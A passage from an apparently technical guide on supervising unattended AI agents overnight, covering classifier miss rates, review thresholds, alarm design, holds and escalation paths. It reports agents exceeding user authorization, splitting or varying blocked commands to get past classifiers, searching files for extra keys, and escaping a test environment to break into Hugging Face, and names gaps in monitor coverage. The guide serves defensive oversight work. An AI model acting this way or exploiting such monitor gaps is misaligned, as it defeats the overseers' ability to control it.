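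A team could add another check before the review queue. If it did as well as Anthropic's slower check, it would reduce the 408 flags to about 26, of which seven would be real. That would just fit the budget and raise precision to 28 percent. The gain would probably be smaller, because the easy false alarms are already gone and a similar model reading the same text tends to repeat the same mistakes.

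The extra check should therefore use information that the earlier ones lacked, such as the results of the tool calls and what the agent did next. Anthropic withholds those results and the agent's own explanations from its classifier, because hostile text in a result could mislead it and the agent's explanations could persuade it to make a bad decision. Including this material also lowered the classifier's performance in tests. A check that only decides which blocked actions a person reads first can use it more safely, because an error there does not let an action through.

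### Why the miss rate depends on the work

An independent test produced a much worse figure for auto mode. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts for operations work, such as cancelling jobs and restarting services. Each prompt made the user's intention clear but left open which targets the agent could touch, how far the effects could spread or how risky the work was. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and a language model judged each one against a list of what the user had authorized. People who checked 50 of those judgments agreed with 44.

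Auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the 253 actions that went beyond the authorization (95 percent confidence interval about 74 to 87 percent), 64 points more than Anthropic's figure of 17 percent. About 11 of those points come from coverage, because auto mode doesn't send every action to its classifier. Of the 253 actions, 93 never reached the classifier, and the miss rate on the other 160 was 70.3 percent.

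The choice of cases probably explains most of the remaining gap between the two figures. Ji and colleagues deliberately made authorization hard to judge, and this difficulty was also the most common reason for the misses that Anthropic examined. They attribute the gap to a different workload and do not think the figures contradict each other. Their test was limited to one agent model, simulated systems and a single run of each prompt, all in April 2026. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then.

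Five tests of auto mode now give very different miss rates.

| What the classifier had to catch | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Plainly dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers | 11% |
| Real actions that went beyond the request | 17% |
| Actions in deliberately ambiguous operations tasks | 70% of those examined, 81% of all |

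The versions of the classifier differ, so the table doesn't fairly rank the tasks. But it shows why a team can't copy a miss rate from a product announcement into its own plans. Anthropic says that the 7 percent does not apply to real traffic.

For the worked case, 17 percent is the more reasonable assumption because most of the 500 runs are routine. However, the dangerous actions may come mainly from the few runs with vague instructions. If all ten came from those runs, and auto mode performed as it did for Ji and colleagues, it would catch about two of them instead of eight.

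Vague tasks also produce more false alarms. Auto mode wrongly blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless actions that its classifier examined in this test, and the rate was higher for high-risk tasks than for low-risk ones. If 1,000 of the team's harmless actions a night came from tasks this vague, they would produce about 320 false alarms, nearly as many as the other 99,000 actions. Stating in the stored prompt which systems and files an agent may change could therefore reduce the number of alarms more than adjusting the classifier would.

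### What OpenAI's low alert rate means

OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents produced roughly 1,000 moderate alerts in five months after automated filtering, or about seven a day, from tens of millions of runs. OpenAI sent the more serious cases to people for review within 30 minutes. At 12 minutes each, seven alerts would take about an hour and a half to review, so people can keep up with automated monitoring even at that scale.

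The low number of alerts does not show that dangerous behavior is equally rare. Seven alerts a day could mean that the monitor caught all seven problems, that it caught seven of 70, or that every alert was false. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to test the monitor on known problems and read a sample of the runs it did not flag.

An absence of alerts means even less where the monitor is not running. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's monitors of agents' reasoning did not cover those tests. The investigation began on July 19, after a different kind of detector raised a security alert about unusual identity-related requests. OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged its security team more than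 a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That may well be true, but OpenAI had already used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitoring, so this was an easier test than a new incident would be.

OpenAI has since extended and rebuilt the system. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes lightweight detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators that use more computing power. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding a concern. Monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. By October, the system had four automated layers before any human response, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The design follows the same logic as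 Anthropic's two checks, with lightweight detectors first and people last.

Customers of such monitoring also need to check its coverage. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, says that coverage depends on which programming interface an application uses, and that one common interface has none. A team that receives no alerts may be using the unmonitored interface. The guide also says that a flag is only a reason to review the agent's actions and doesn't establish that the agent did anything wrong. Reviewers should record their conclusions separately from the flags, or the team will count flags as incidents.

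### Choosing a threshold

Reviewing an action is worthwhile when the loss it is expected to prevent is greater than the cost of the review:

flag when p × L > C

A review is worth its cost when pL > C, where p is the probability that the action is dangerous, L is the loss if nobody intervenes and C is the cost of the review. This means a review is worthwhile when p is above C / L. If a 12-minute review costs $20, for example, the threshold is $20 divided by L.

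| Loss if the action is dangerous | Review if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| $200 | 10% |
| $2,000 | 1% |
| $20,000 | 0.1% |

A single threshold for all actions is a mistake, because a 1 percent chance of danger is low enough to ignore when an agent edits a draft but far too high to ignore when it changes customer records.

L should include only the loss that a review could still prevent. That loss is usually close to zero for an action the software has blocked, which is another reason not to send most of the 408 flags to people. It can also be low for an action that is finished and irreversible, although a review may prevent the next one. The cost C is much higher for a page than for a review item, so many events should wait for a morning review instead of waking somebody.

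The rule assumes that the team can buy as many reviews as it wants at $20 each. With a fixed budget, reading one item means leaving another unread, so the real cost of a review includes the loss that reading the other item could have prevented. Suppose the 408 flags have the following expected losses (p × L). The figures are invented.

| Flags | Expected loss of each | Worth $20? | Among the top 30? |
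|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | $300 | Yes | Yes |
| 80 | $100 | Yes | No |
| 298 | $5 | No | No |

Based on cost alone, the reviewers should read 110 items, which would take 22 hours. They have time for only 30, so the threshold rises from $20 to somewhere between $100 and $300. If failed runs and random checks take up ten of those 30 places, half of the $300 items also go unread.

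The gap between the two thresholds is useful to whoever sets the budget. The 80 unread items have a total expected loss of $8,000 a night, and reading them would cost $1,600. If those estimates are even roughly right, the team should hire another reviewer or take away the permissions that create the risk.

A fixed threshold that lets through 30 items on average will let through more than 30 on about half of all nights. Reading the top 30 every day keeps the number constant, but on quiet days some of those items won't be worth reading. The team can combine the two by ranking everything above $20 and reading at most the top 30.

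All of this depends on p being a real probability, and classifier scores often are not. The text classifier in *Parallax* scored all 14 of its false alarms as certain. A team can check its own scores by grouping past flags by score and counting how many in each group were dangerous. Ranking needs less precision than the cost rule, since the scores only have to be in the right order.

This is difficult to measure when events are rare. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 items are defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about two, so a single miss would change the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak suggests instead taking equal numbers of routine, borderline and defective items, then weighting the results to match real traffic. In the worked case, dangerous actions are much rarer than the defects in Jarmak's example, so the team will have to collect past incidents or create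 test cases.

It should also try a new threshold on recorded runs before relying on it. OpenAI did something similar with its monitor for long runs, recreating a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low-severity. It started with deliberately cautious settings, then adjusted them to reduce needless interruptions. Starting cautiously suits unattended agents as long as the early flags go to a log or back to the agent. If a cautious detector alerted the overseer's phone directly, the overseer would lose patience with the interruptions within a week.

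### Alarms that repeat

Even a well-chosen threshold can trigger the same alarm repeatedly. Control engineers have three standard remedies, and all of them work for agents.

A deadband is a gap between the level that starts an alarm and the level that clears it. Suppose an alarm starts when an agent spends more than $50 an hour. If spending moves between $48 and $52, the alarm will keep starting and clearing all night. If it clears only below $40, the same spending sets off one alarm. The hospital patient whose heart rate hovered around the limit of 130 set off repeated alarms in much the same way, and a deadband might have prevented many of them.

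Delays deal with conditions that come and go. An on-delay starts the alarm only after a condition has lasted for a set time, which filters out faults that fix themselves. An off-delay clears the alarm only after the condition has been gone for a set time. Merging combines repeated alarms into one item with a count.

Suppose an agent can't reach a database. Starting at 1 a.m., it retries every three minutes, 40 times in all, and successfully reads some files between attempts. The simplest alarm treats each failure as a new problem and each success as a recovery.

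| Treatment | Result of the 40 retries | Result of one brief failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 alarms | 1 alarm |
| On-delay of ten minutes | No alarm | No alarm |
| Off-delay of five minutes | 1 alarm, at 1:00 | 1 alarm |
| Both delays | 1 alarm, at 1:10 | No alarm |
| Merging only | 1 item with a count of 40 | 1 item with a count of 1 |

The on-delay alone is dangerous here because each success resets the clock. The failure never appears to last ten minutes, so nobody is alerted to two hours of lost work. Adding the off-delay fixes this, because three minutes without a failure is too short to count as a recovery.

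An on-delay also uses up some of the overseer's response time. If the overseer has 24 minutes to stop a growing harm, a 10-minute delay leaves 14. An event that does its damage at once, such as an agent using someone else's credential, should set off an alarm the first time, without a delay.

A reasonable rule is to merge alarms that share the same run, kind of action, target and reason for failure. A broader rule can hide a new problem inside an old item. For example, if the agent gives up on one database and starts trying to reach another, the software should open a new item. Each merged item should show the number of attempts, the times of the first and last, and whether any succeeded. A success after 39 refusals may be the most important event of the night, so it should move the item up the queue even if a reviewer has already closed it.

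The number of attempts matters because each one gives a detector another chance to make a mistake. If a classifier missed 17 percent of dangerous actions independently each time, an agent that made three attempts would get at least one through 43 percent of the time. The real figure should be lower because a classifier will usually give identical attempts the same answer, but it rises if the agent varies its attempts.

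Repetition alone is a poor sign of trouble. One rule tested in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* was meant to catch agents stuck in a loop by stopping them after more than three identical calls. It raised a false alarm on an agent that kept rereading a list of email labels while adding new ones, so each reading could return something different. Counting repeated failures, or repeated calls that return the same result, would avoid this mistake.

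Retries also distort false-positive counts. Ji and colleagues found that agents sometimes split a blocked command into separate attempts, and each attempt added to the count. The hypothetical team's 400 false flags could be 400 separate misjudgments or ten agents that each tried 40 times. The team should count flags both before and after merging retries, because separate misjudgments call for a better classifier, while repeated attempts by ten agents call for a fix to those ten runs.

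Some of the repetition comes from the software that runs the agents. Many programs automatically retry any failed request, which helps after a brief network fault, but a request refused on safety grounds should not be retried. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers not to retry a workflow that its monitor has blocked. These refusals have their own error code so that programs can recognize them.

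## What an agent does while nobody answers

An overseer who is asleep, out of range or already dealing with another page may not answer a new one. Industrial plants plan for this by using automatic equipment to prevent accidents where they can, with the operator's response as an extra layer of protection. A team running unattended agents likewise has to decide before each run starts what the agent will do if nobody answers.

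### How much protection a page provides

HSE's *Control systems*, guidance for sites with major accident hazards, does not normally count alarms as safety equipment. Alarms give an operator the chance to correct a fault before automatic protection has to act. For planning, HSE assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action about one time in ten when action is needed, even in a well-designed system. A site that takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps checking them, may be able to claim one failure in 100, but no better.

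A team can therefore credit a page with cutting a risk by a factor of about ten. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, even an alarm credited with that reduction needs more documentation, training and testing than an ordinary one. A site that claims a larger reduction has to treat the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the operator's equipment as one safety system and build all of it to a stricter standard.

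The hypothetical team accepts an average of at most 0.7 pages a night, or about 255 a year. At one failure in ten, its overseers would mishandle or miss about 25 of them. HSE's figure also assumes a good control room, and an overseer who has just woken up probably does worse.

The detector has failures of its own. If it catches 83 percent of dangerous events, as auto mode's classifier did on Anthropic's real examples, and the overseer handles 90 percent of the pages correctly, then:

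share handled = 0.83 × 0.90 = 75%

That cuts the risk by a factor of four. An overseer who failed once in 100 times would raise the share to 82 percent and cut the risk by a factor of less than six, so training the overseer can't make up for a weak detector.

People may also be reluctant to stop something that is still running. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes a 1994 accident in which too many alarms made the operators less effective. Staff also tried to keep a unit running when they should have shut it down. An automatic stop doesn't depend on anyone being willing to discard a night's work.

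### Eighty minutes from fault to response

The time that matters runs from when the harm starts until somebody stops it. In an unattended run, the steps might take this long.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| A monitor detects the problem | 30 |
| The alarm reaches the overseer's phone | 5 |
| The overseer wakes up and acknowledges it | 15 |
| The overseer works out what is wrong | 20 |
| The overseer stops the harm | 10 |
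| Total | 80 |

These are planning figures that a team should replace with times from its own drills. The last two steps make up the 30 minutes that the hypothetical team allowed for handling a page. Even a fairly slow agent can do a lot in 80 minutes.

| Harm | Assumed speed | Total after 80 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database table | One command | The whole table, within seconds |
| Sending wrong emails | 10 a minute | 800 emails |
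| Renting cloud computers | $40 a minute | $3,200 |
| Making more tool calls | 4 a minute | 320 calls, if the run lasts that long |

At four calls a minute, a run of 200 calls finishes in 50 minutes, so it would end before the overseer could stop it. Faster detection helps only up to a point. Even if the monitor noticed the wrong emails immediately, the other steps would still take 50 minutes, and the agent would send 500 emails in that time, more than the 300 the team could correct by hand.

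When an agent can do harm before a person responds, the team needs a hold, an automatic pause or restriction that keeps the agent in a safe state until someone answers. The alarm then only notifies the overseer that the hold is in place. A hold prevents harm during the 50 minutes a person takes to respond, but not during the 30 minutes before the problem is detected, when the agent could send 300 emails. If the harm would happen faster than detection or be irreversible, the check has to come before the action, as it does in auto mode.

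A speed limit is another option:

highest safe speed = harm the team can accept / response time = 300 / 80 = 3.75 emails a minute

Below that speed, a page can arrive in time to be useful. Roughly one page in ten will still fail, so a speed limit alone is enough only for harm the team could tolerate.

### Making a hold dependable

HSE distinguishes interlocks from trips, and agents have close equivalents of both. An interlock prevents one dangerous action, much as auto mode refuses a single command. A trip brings equipment to a safe state after it passes a limit, which is like pausing an agent's whole run. Interlocks reset themselves, but HSE does not want trips to do so unless the site can justify it.

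Agent software can easily break that rule because schedulers often restart whatever has stopped. The release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200* include a fix for background sessions that stalled, restarted and then repeated a turn the user had cancelled. The hypothetical team retries failed runs automatically, so it should give safety stops a separate status that the retry software ignores.

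HSE also wants protection to be independent of the system it protects. For an agent, this means a hold should not depend on an instruction staying in the model's context. If a user tells Claude not to push code, auto mode's classifier will block a push, but Anthropic warns that this boundary can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation and drops the message. A written deny rule avoids this problem. For the most serious harms, removing the credential or network connection that the action needs is safer still.

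The check can also fail. When Anthropic's server returns no verdict on an action it was supposed to review, Claude Code blocks the action. Developers who write their own checks have to choose this behavior. In November, Anthropic added an option that blocks an action if the developer's check fails. Previously, the action would have gone ahead (Anthropic, 2026).

HSE expects protection systems to show both that they had to act and that the necessary actions took place. A message that the software has asked a run to pause shows only the first. In Anthropic's case of the queued deletions, ending the agent's process might have left the deletions in the queue. The hold should also freeze the queue, confirm that nothing is still executing, and page the overseer if it cannot.

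### Choosing a default

Many unanswered requests are for permission or information and don't involve any harm yet. The team has six main options for what the agent does while nobody answers.

| Default | Suitable when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the action and continue | The rest of the task is useful without it | The agent finds a poor substitute or a way around the refusal |
| Pause the run | The next step depends on the answer and can wait | Other work may be waiting for the same files or data |
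| Switch to read-only | The cause is unclear and the agent can investigate further | The agent can still read secrets, and may be able to send them out |
| End the run | The agent keeps making blocked attempts, or its state is unreliable | Work stays half finished |
| Undo the work | The team has tested a complete way back | Undoing can erase evidence or other people's later changes |
| Proceed after a timeout | Every likely answer is harmless and easy to reverse | Nobody may have seen the question |

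The best general default is to refuse the action and let the agent continue, since this prevents the harm and saves the rest of the night's work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where a second agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox (the restricted area in which the agent can work freely). In the paper's illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

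At the same rates, the hypothetical team's 100,000 actions would produce 70 refusals and 30 stopped runs a night. Those 30 runs would fill the review queue. These rates vary with the work and the sandbox. Where possible, an agent should finish the parts of its task that don't depend on the refused action and list what it left out.

The agent also needs accurate information about why it can't proceed. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex reports a timeout separately from a refusal and tells the agent that a timeout does not prove an action unsafe. The code editor Cursor has reported silence as a rejection, according to a reply in the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*. A request to switch modes expires after 15 seconds, and if the user is in another window, the agent receives a message that the user rejected the switch. The agent may then avoid a good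 approach, and the record will wrongly show that the user rejected the switch.

Claude Code handles an absent user sensibly when a command would delete something critical, such as the home directory. According to Anthropic, in auto mode the terminal waits two minutes for an answer and then refuses the command. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further deletions of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message. A user who is present can therefore still decide, and the prompts delay an unattended run by at most six minutes.

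Pausing can waste far more time. In Anthropic's developer toolkit, a request for permission or a clarifying question halts execution until the application returns a response. An agent that asks at 11 p.m. and gets its answer at 9 a.m. loses ten hours. Teams can avoid this with a setting Anthropic introduced in November 2026, which refuses any call that would otherwise wait for permission and lets the turn continue.

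Read-only access works well when an agent has found something odd. The agent can collect logs and write a proposal, so the morning reviewer gets a diagnosis instead of just a question. But reading can still be harmful. The agent that searched configuration files for other keys was only reading, so a read-only hold should also block outgoing connections and access to credentials.

Undoing an action needs the most preparation, and an agent should not improvise it while nobody is available to answer. Discarding a separate code branch is usually safe, but nobody can unsend an email. The commands for undoing are also dangerous, and by default auto mode blocks several that would discard uncommitted changes.

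Several products have let the agent proceed after a timeout. The blog post *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* complains that Claude Code waited 60 seconds for an answer to a question, then chose one itself and carried on. Version 2.1.200 made waiting the default, but users can still choose a timeout. *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* (Tsukuboshi, 2026) recommends the setting for people who step away and would otherwise come back to an agent that has done nothing. A timeout is reasonable for a choice between two chart colors but a poor way to choose which database to change.

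Jules, a coding agent from Google, also proceeds without an answer, but at an earlier stage. According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, Jules presents a plan before writing any code, and a timer eventually approves it if the user has left the page. Google later added a second agent to criticize plans that no person reviews. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5 percent reduction in task failures. That is a good reason to add such a critic, but the figure doesn't measure safety, because an agent can complete a task and still do something its owner would have forbidden.

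In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, people coped best when the software acted unless they vetoed it within 30 seconds, but they were awake and looking at the screen. At 3 a.m. almost nobody will use a veto, so the action will go ahead whether or not the overseer would have agreed.

### Limits on repeated refusals

An agent that continues after one refusal may be refused again, and at some point repeated attempts become a reason to stop the run. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026. At first, auto mode ended any run without an interface after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

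The limits still apply, and users can't change them, but reaching one no longer ends such a run. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the software refuses the action and Claude keeps working.

The new rule saves runs that reach the limit because of false alarms, but it also gives an agent that is working around a block more chances to get past the classifier. The hypothetical team's plan relied on an automatic stop after repeated denials, so the team now has to build one, for example a small program outside the agent that counts refusals and ends the run.

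OpenAI still has a hard stop in Codex, which interrupts the current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Codex would not stop an agent that met one refusal in every six reviews, because the agent would never have more than nine in the last 50. An interactive Claude Code session with the same pattern would reach its limit of 20 refusals after about 120 reviews.

A limit of three in a row can also stop harmless work. In Ji and colleagues' vague operations tasks, auto mode wrongly blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless actions it examined. If those errors were independent and only examined actions counted, the average number of actions before three refusals in a row would be:

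(1 − 0.319³) / (0.319³ × (1 − 0.319)) = about 44

An agent with a vague task could therefore reach the limit quite early in a 200-call run without doing anything wrong. The team's own counter should reflect what the agent attempted. Three tries at the same forbidden deletion justify ending the run, while three unrelated refusals probably mean the prompt or the permissions need changing.

### What stopping can cost

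An agent can do damage by stopping at the wrong point in a task. For example, if an agent is moving customer records to a new database and stops after switching half of the company's programs to it, some programs will write new orders to the old database and others to the new one. Somebody will then have to merge the two sets of orders by hand.

Locks are a less obvious problem. A program locks a table so that nothing else can change it during an update. If the agent takes a lock at 2:10 a.m. and a hold pauses it at 2:12, every other run that needs the table may wait until 9 a.m. The lock can be set to expire unless the agent renews it, but then other programs may read a half-finished update. It is safer to group the changes in a transaction, which a database applies either completely or not at all, and have the hold cancel the transaction before releasing the lock.

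Deadlines limit how long a hold can last. Suppose a payroll file is due at 6 a.m., the agent pauses at 1 a.m., and it needs 40 minutes of work after it gets an answer. The overseer's part of the response takes 50 minutes:

latest time to page = 6:00 − 40 minutes − 50 minutes = 4:30

The team can use the hours before 4:30 for automatic retries or another check, which may make the page unnecessary. But one page in ten may fail, so the team should page earlier to leave time to reach somebody else.

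People also turn off holds that interrupt harmless work. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex users responded to approval requests by switching to a mode with no enforced limits, or by writing rules so broad that they had much the same effect. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that began with "python", which can run almost anything. Anthropic similarly found that in June 2026, 49.5 percent of its active command-line users had written a rule to pre-approve some shell commands. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed an interpreter such as Python.

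Auto mode ignores these broad rules while it is on, but other tools may not. If harmless actions keep triggering holds, OpenAI recommends changing the sandbox first. A team can allow only the scratch folder or test command the agent needs, which removes the interruption and keeps the hold in place for everything else.

### Choosing stopping points in advance

An agent in the middle of a task is in a poor position to decide where it can safely stop, so the team should mark those points when it writes the task. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes something similar for whole applications. In its design, a specification lists the agents, the tools and the points where execution pauses for a person. The surrounding software enforces the limits, so they don't depend on the agent's self-restraint.

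To find the safe points, the team can ask three questions about the end of each step in a task. If the agent stopped there, would the system still work? Would anything else have to wait? Could another run, or a person, pick up from there? For the move to a new database, the answers might look like this.

| Step | Safe to stop afterwards? | If a hold arrives during the step |
|---|---|---|
| Back up the old database | Yes | Stop and delete the partial backup later |
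| Copy the records to the new one | Yes, because every program still uses the old one | Stop and keep a note of the last record |
| Lock the old database and copy recent changes | No, because other programs are waiting | Cancel and release the lock |
| Switch all programs to the new database | Only after a test confirms that they work | Finish the switch, or reverse it if the test fails |
| Delete the old database | Nothing can bring it back except the backup | Do not start without a person's approval |

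The agent should request approval before taking the lock. A fixed script should then carry out the lock and the switch together, because it is quicker and more predictable than an agent choosing each command. If nobody answers, the run ends after the copy, and the reviewers find it in the morning and can approve the switch during working hours. The old database can stay for another week, which uses a little storage but lets the team return to it if the switch goes wrong.

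Most holds can wait for the next safe point, but some can't. If an agent is sending customer data to an unknown address, the hold should cut the connection at once, even if that leaves a migration half-finished. The team should record which events justify an immediate stop, because the software has to make that choice without human input.

The team should then test the stopping points by interrupting a copy of the task at every step, including in the middle, and checking what remains locked, queued or half written. Testing only complete runs doesn't show whether the agent can stop safely at those points.

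Reviewers can settle some questions before night. If ten of the 500 runs include a step like the switch, the reviewers can read those ten plans in the afternoon and approve or refuse the risky steps. The plans count toward the 30 daily items. Each approval should name the exact systems and hours it covers, so that the agent can't treat it as permission for anything else.

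## Who is called, in what order and how fast

A hold gives the team time, but a person still has to decide what happens next. The team therefore needs an escalation path, an ordered list of the people an alarm goes to and how long each has to acknowledge it. The hypothetical team has one person on call, and if that person sleeps through the phone ringing, the alarm has to reach somebody else.

### Ships with nobody in the engine room

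Many merchant ships leave the engine room empty at night while the engineers sleep. SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, allows this only if the ship is as safe as it would be with people in the engine room. The alarms have to reach the engineers' shared rooms and cabins, and the switch that selects which cabin receives them must always leave at least one cabin connected.

The engineer on duty then has to go to the engine room or its control room to acknowledge the alarm. If nobody does so within a set time, a second alarm sounds throughout the engineers' quarters to summon help. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets the limit at five minutes in its *Code on Alerts and Indicators, 2009*.

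The code also covers the engineer who answers an alarm. A separate timer starts automatically when the engineer goes to the engine room. Unless the engineer resets it at least every 30 minutes, an alarm sounds on the bridge or in the officers' quarters. A warning signal three minutes beforehand gives a busy engineer the chance to reset the timer.

On a ship's bridge, the officer on watch may fall asleep or become ill. IMO's *Performance standards for a bridge navigational watch alarm system (BNWAS)* describes a timer that the officer has to keep resetting. If the officer stops, the system alerts more and more people.

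| Step | Shortest setting | Longest setting |
|---|---|---|
| A light flashes on the bridge | 3 min | 12 min |
| An alarm sounds on the bridge | 3 min 15 s | 12 min 15 s |
| An alarm sounds for the master or a backup officer | 3 min 30 s | 12 min 30 s |
| An alarm sounds for other crew who could act | 5 min | 15 min 30 s |

On-call software teams work to similar times. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of five minutes for services that users depend on directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. Some of Google's teams also have a secondary engineer who receives the pages the primary misses.

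A ship's master sleeps a short walk from the bridge, and the IMO allows a longer delay on larger ships because the walk takes longer. An overseer at home needs longer still, so an agent team should base its timers on response times in its own drills rather than copy the shortest marine timers.

The marine system also works badly when there are too many alarms. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) analyzed more than 40 million alarm events on 11 ships and found that crews routinely got more alarms than they could handle. On ships with unattended engine rooms, alarms disrupted 63 percent of rest periods, according to Riviera's *Lloyd's Register alarm overload undermines ship safety*. An escalation path makes this worse, because every alarm that one tired person misses wakes another. The hypothetical team should get its pages under the nightly limit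 before adding more people to the path.

### Acknowledging an alarm and resolving it

The International Maritime Organization distinguishes between silencing an alarm, acknowledging it and resetting it, and the crew can reset an alarm only after correcting the fault. Paging software often doesn't separate these steps clearly, so a half-asleep overseer can tap a button and go back to sleep, leaving a false record that somebody is dealing with the problem.

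| Action | On a ship | For an agent team |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The sound stops | The phone stops ringing, but the escalation timer keeps running |
| Acknowledge | The light changes from flashing to steady | One named person takes charge, and the software stops calling others |
| Resolve | The light goes out once the fault is gone | The alarm closes once somebody has confirmed that the harm has stopped |

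The bridge timer has safeguards against a careless reset. The officer can reset it only from a place with a proper view ahead, and holding the button down does not extend the time. The team could similarly let the overseer silence a page from the phone's lock screen but require them to open the run's details to acknowledge it. That adds perhaps a minute and makes it more likely that the overseer is awake.

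A second timer should start after the acknowledgment, like the one for the lone engineer. Thirty minutes is too long if the whole problem has a one-hour limit, so the team allows 20 minutes, its planning figure for working out what is wrong. An overseer who needs longer can press a button to continue. If they don't press it before the timer runs out, the software calls the backup.

Acknowledging one alarm should not mute the next. On a ship, a second fault sets off the alarm again even if the crew is still working on the first.

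### An escalation path for the worked case

The time limit on the alarm determines how long the software can wait before calling the next person. The team gave the alarm for a credential used outside its task a limit of one hour. A full response takes 50 minutes from the alarm, including 20 to reach and wake somebody, 20 to diagnose the problem and 10 to stop the harm. For a second person to finish in time:

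latest call to the backup = 60 − 50 = 10 minutes after the alarm

The manager can be called later because the manager doesn't have to diagnose anything. If two people don't answer, the manager only has to decide whether to stop the agents, which takes 30 minutes, including waking up.

| Minutes after the alarm | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software applies the hold and pages the overseer |
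| 10 | Nobody has acknowledged, so the software calls the backup, who is one of the two daytime reviewers, and keeps calling the overseer |
| 20 | The software calls a manager who has authority to stop all 500 runs |
| 40 | The software revokes the credential and stops every run that could have used it |

The ten-minute timer will sometimes wake the backup unnecessarily, because the planning figures allow an overseer up to 20 minutes to acknowledge. For alarms with a longer limit, the team can wait 20 minutes before each new call. Calling everyone at once would be faster still, and IMO allows some ships to do this, but it would wake three people for every page and leave them to sort out who is in charge.

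The path also makes paging deadlines earlier. The team had to page somebody by 4:30 to deliver a payroll file at 6:00. It now has to send the page by 4:20 to leave time for the backup.

The last step should be the narrowest action that ends the danger. SOLAS lets a ship's propulsion shut down automatically only for faults that could cause serious damage, complete breakdown or an explosion, because a ship without engines is in danger too. Stopping all 500 runs makes sense if nobody can tell which ones the problem affects. Otherwise the software should stop only the runs that use the faulty credential, prompt or tool.

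The manager also needs a way to enforce decisions. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work continues, from a gate, which controls what can run next. A manager who replies "stop everything" in a chat channel at 3 a.m. has given only advice unless something connects that message to the scheduler. Everyone on the escalation path should have a working stop control on their own phone or laptop and should have used it in a drill.

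### The chance that nobody answers

Suppose each of the three people misses 20 percent of calls. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same alarm is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Now suppose that a shared fault, such as an outage at the paging company, blocks every call 5 percent of the time. The three people matter only during the other 95 percent:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.0576, or about 5.8%

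The shared fault makes an unanswered alarm seven times as likely. Adding more people would hardly help, because the chance of an unanswered alarm can never fall below 5 percent. A second channel with an independent 5 percent fault rate would help much more, because both channels would fail together only 0.25 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.05). The last column of the table assumes 255 pages a year, the most the team accepts.

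| Arrangement | Chance that nobody answers | Unanswered pages a year |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no shared fault | 20% | 51 |
| Three people, no shared fault | 0.8% | 2 |
| Three people, one channel | 5.8% | 15 |
| Six people, one channel | 5.0% | 13 |
| Three people, two channels | 1.0% | 3 |

With one channel, the final automatic action would occur about 15 times a year, and the paging system would cause 13 of those.

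A second alert channel helps only to the extent that it fails independently of the first. Two apps on the same phone share a battery and a network connection. An app notification and an ordinary phone call are better, especially if different companies deliver them and the call also goes to a second device. Both will still fail if they rely on the same out-of-date list of phone numbers. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) applies the same principle to ships' hardware. Alarm systems need a standby power supply that takes over automatically, and crews should be able to hear the general emergency alarm even if any one circuit fails, as far as is practicable. A paging system can also fail without anyone noticing, so it needs a different kind of check as well.

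The 20 percent figure is an assumption, and missed pages are not fully independent, because all three people may be deeply asleep at 3 a.m. or on the same flight to a company event. The team can replace both figures with results from unannounced test pages.

With two channels, about 1 percent of pages would go unanswered. An unanswered page is then less likely than a wrong decision, since HSE's planning figure is one failed response in ten.

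### Seventeen hours at Marshall

On July 25, 2010, an Enbridge oil pipeline ruptured in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan. The staff controlling it from Edmonton, Alberta, were awake and received alarms within seconds, but they did not recognize the rupture for more than 17 hours. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

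| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5:58 p.m. | The pipe ruptured during a planned shutdown, and three alarms appeared almost at once |
| 6:03 p.m. | A severe leak alarm had appeared. An analyst blamed column separation, a bubble of vapor in the line, and the alarm cleared by itself because the oil had stopped flowing |
| 8:00 p.m. | A new shift began to take over |
| 4:04 a.m. | The new shift restarted the line and pumped for about an hour, despite repeated leak alarms |
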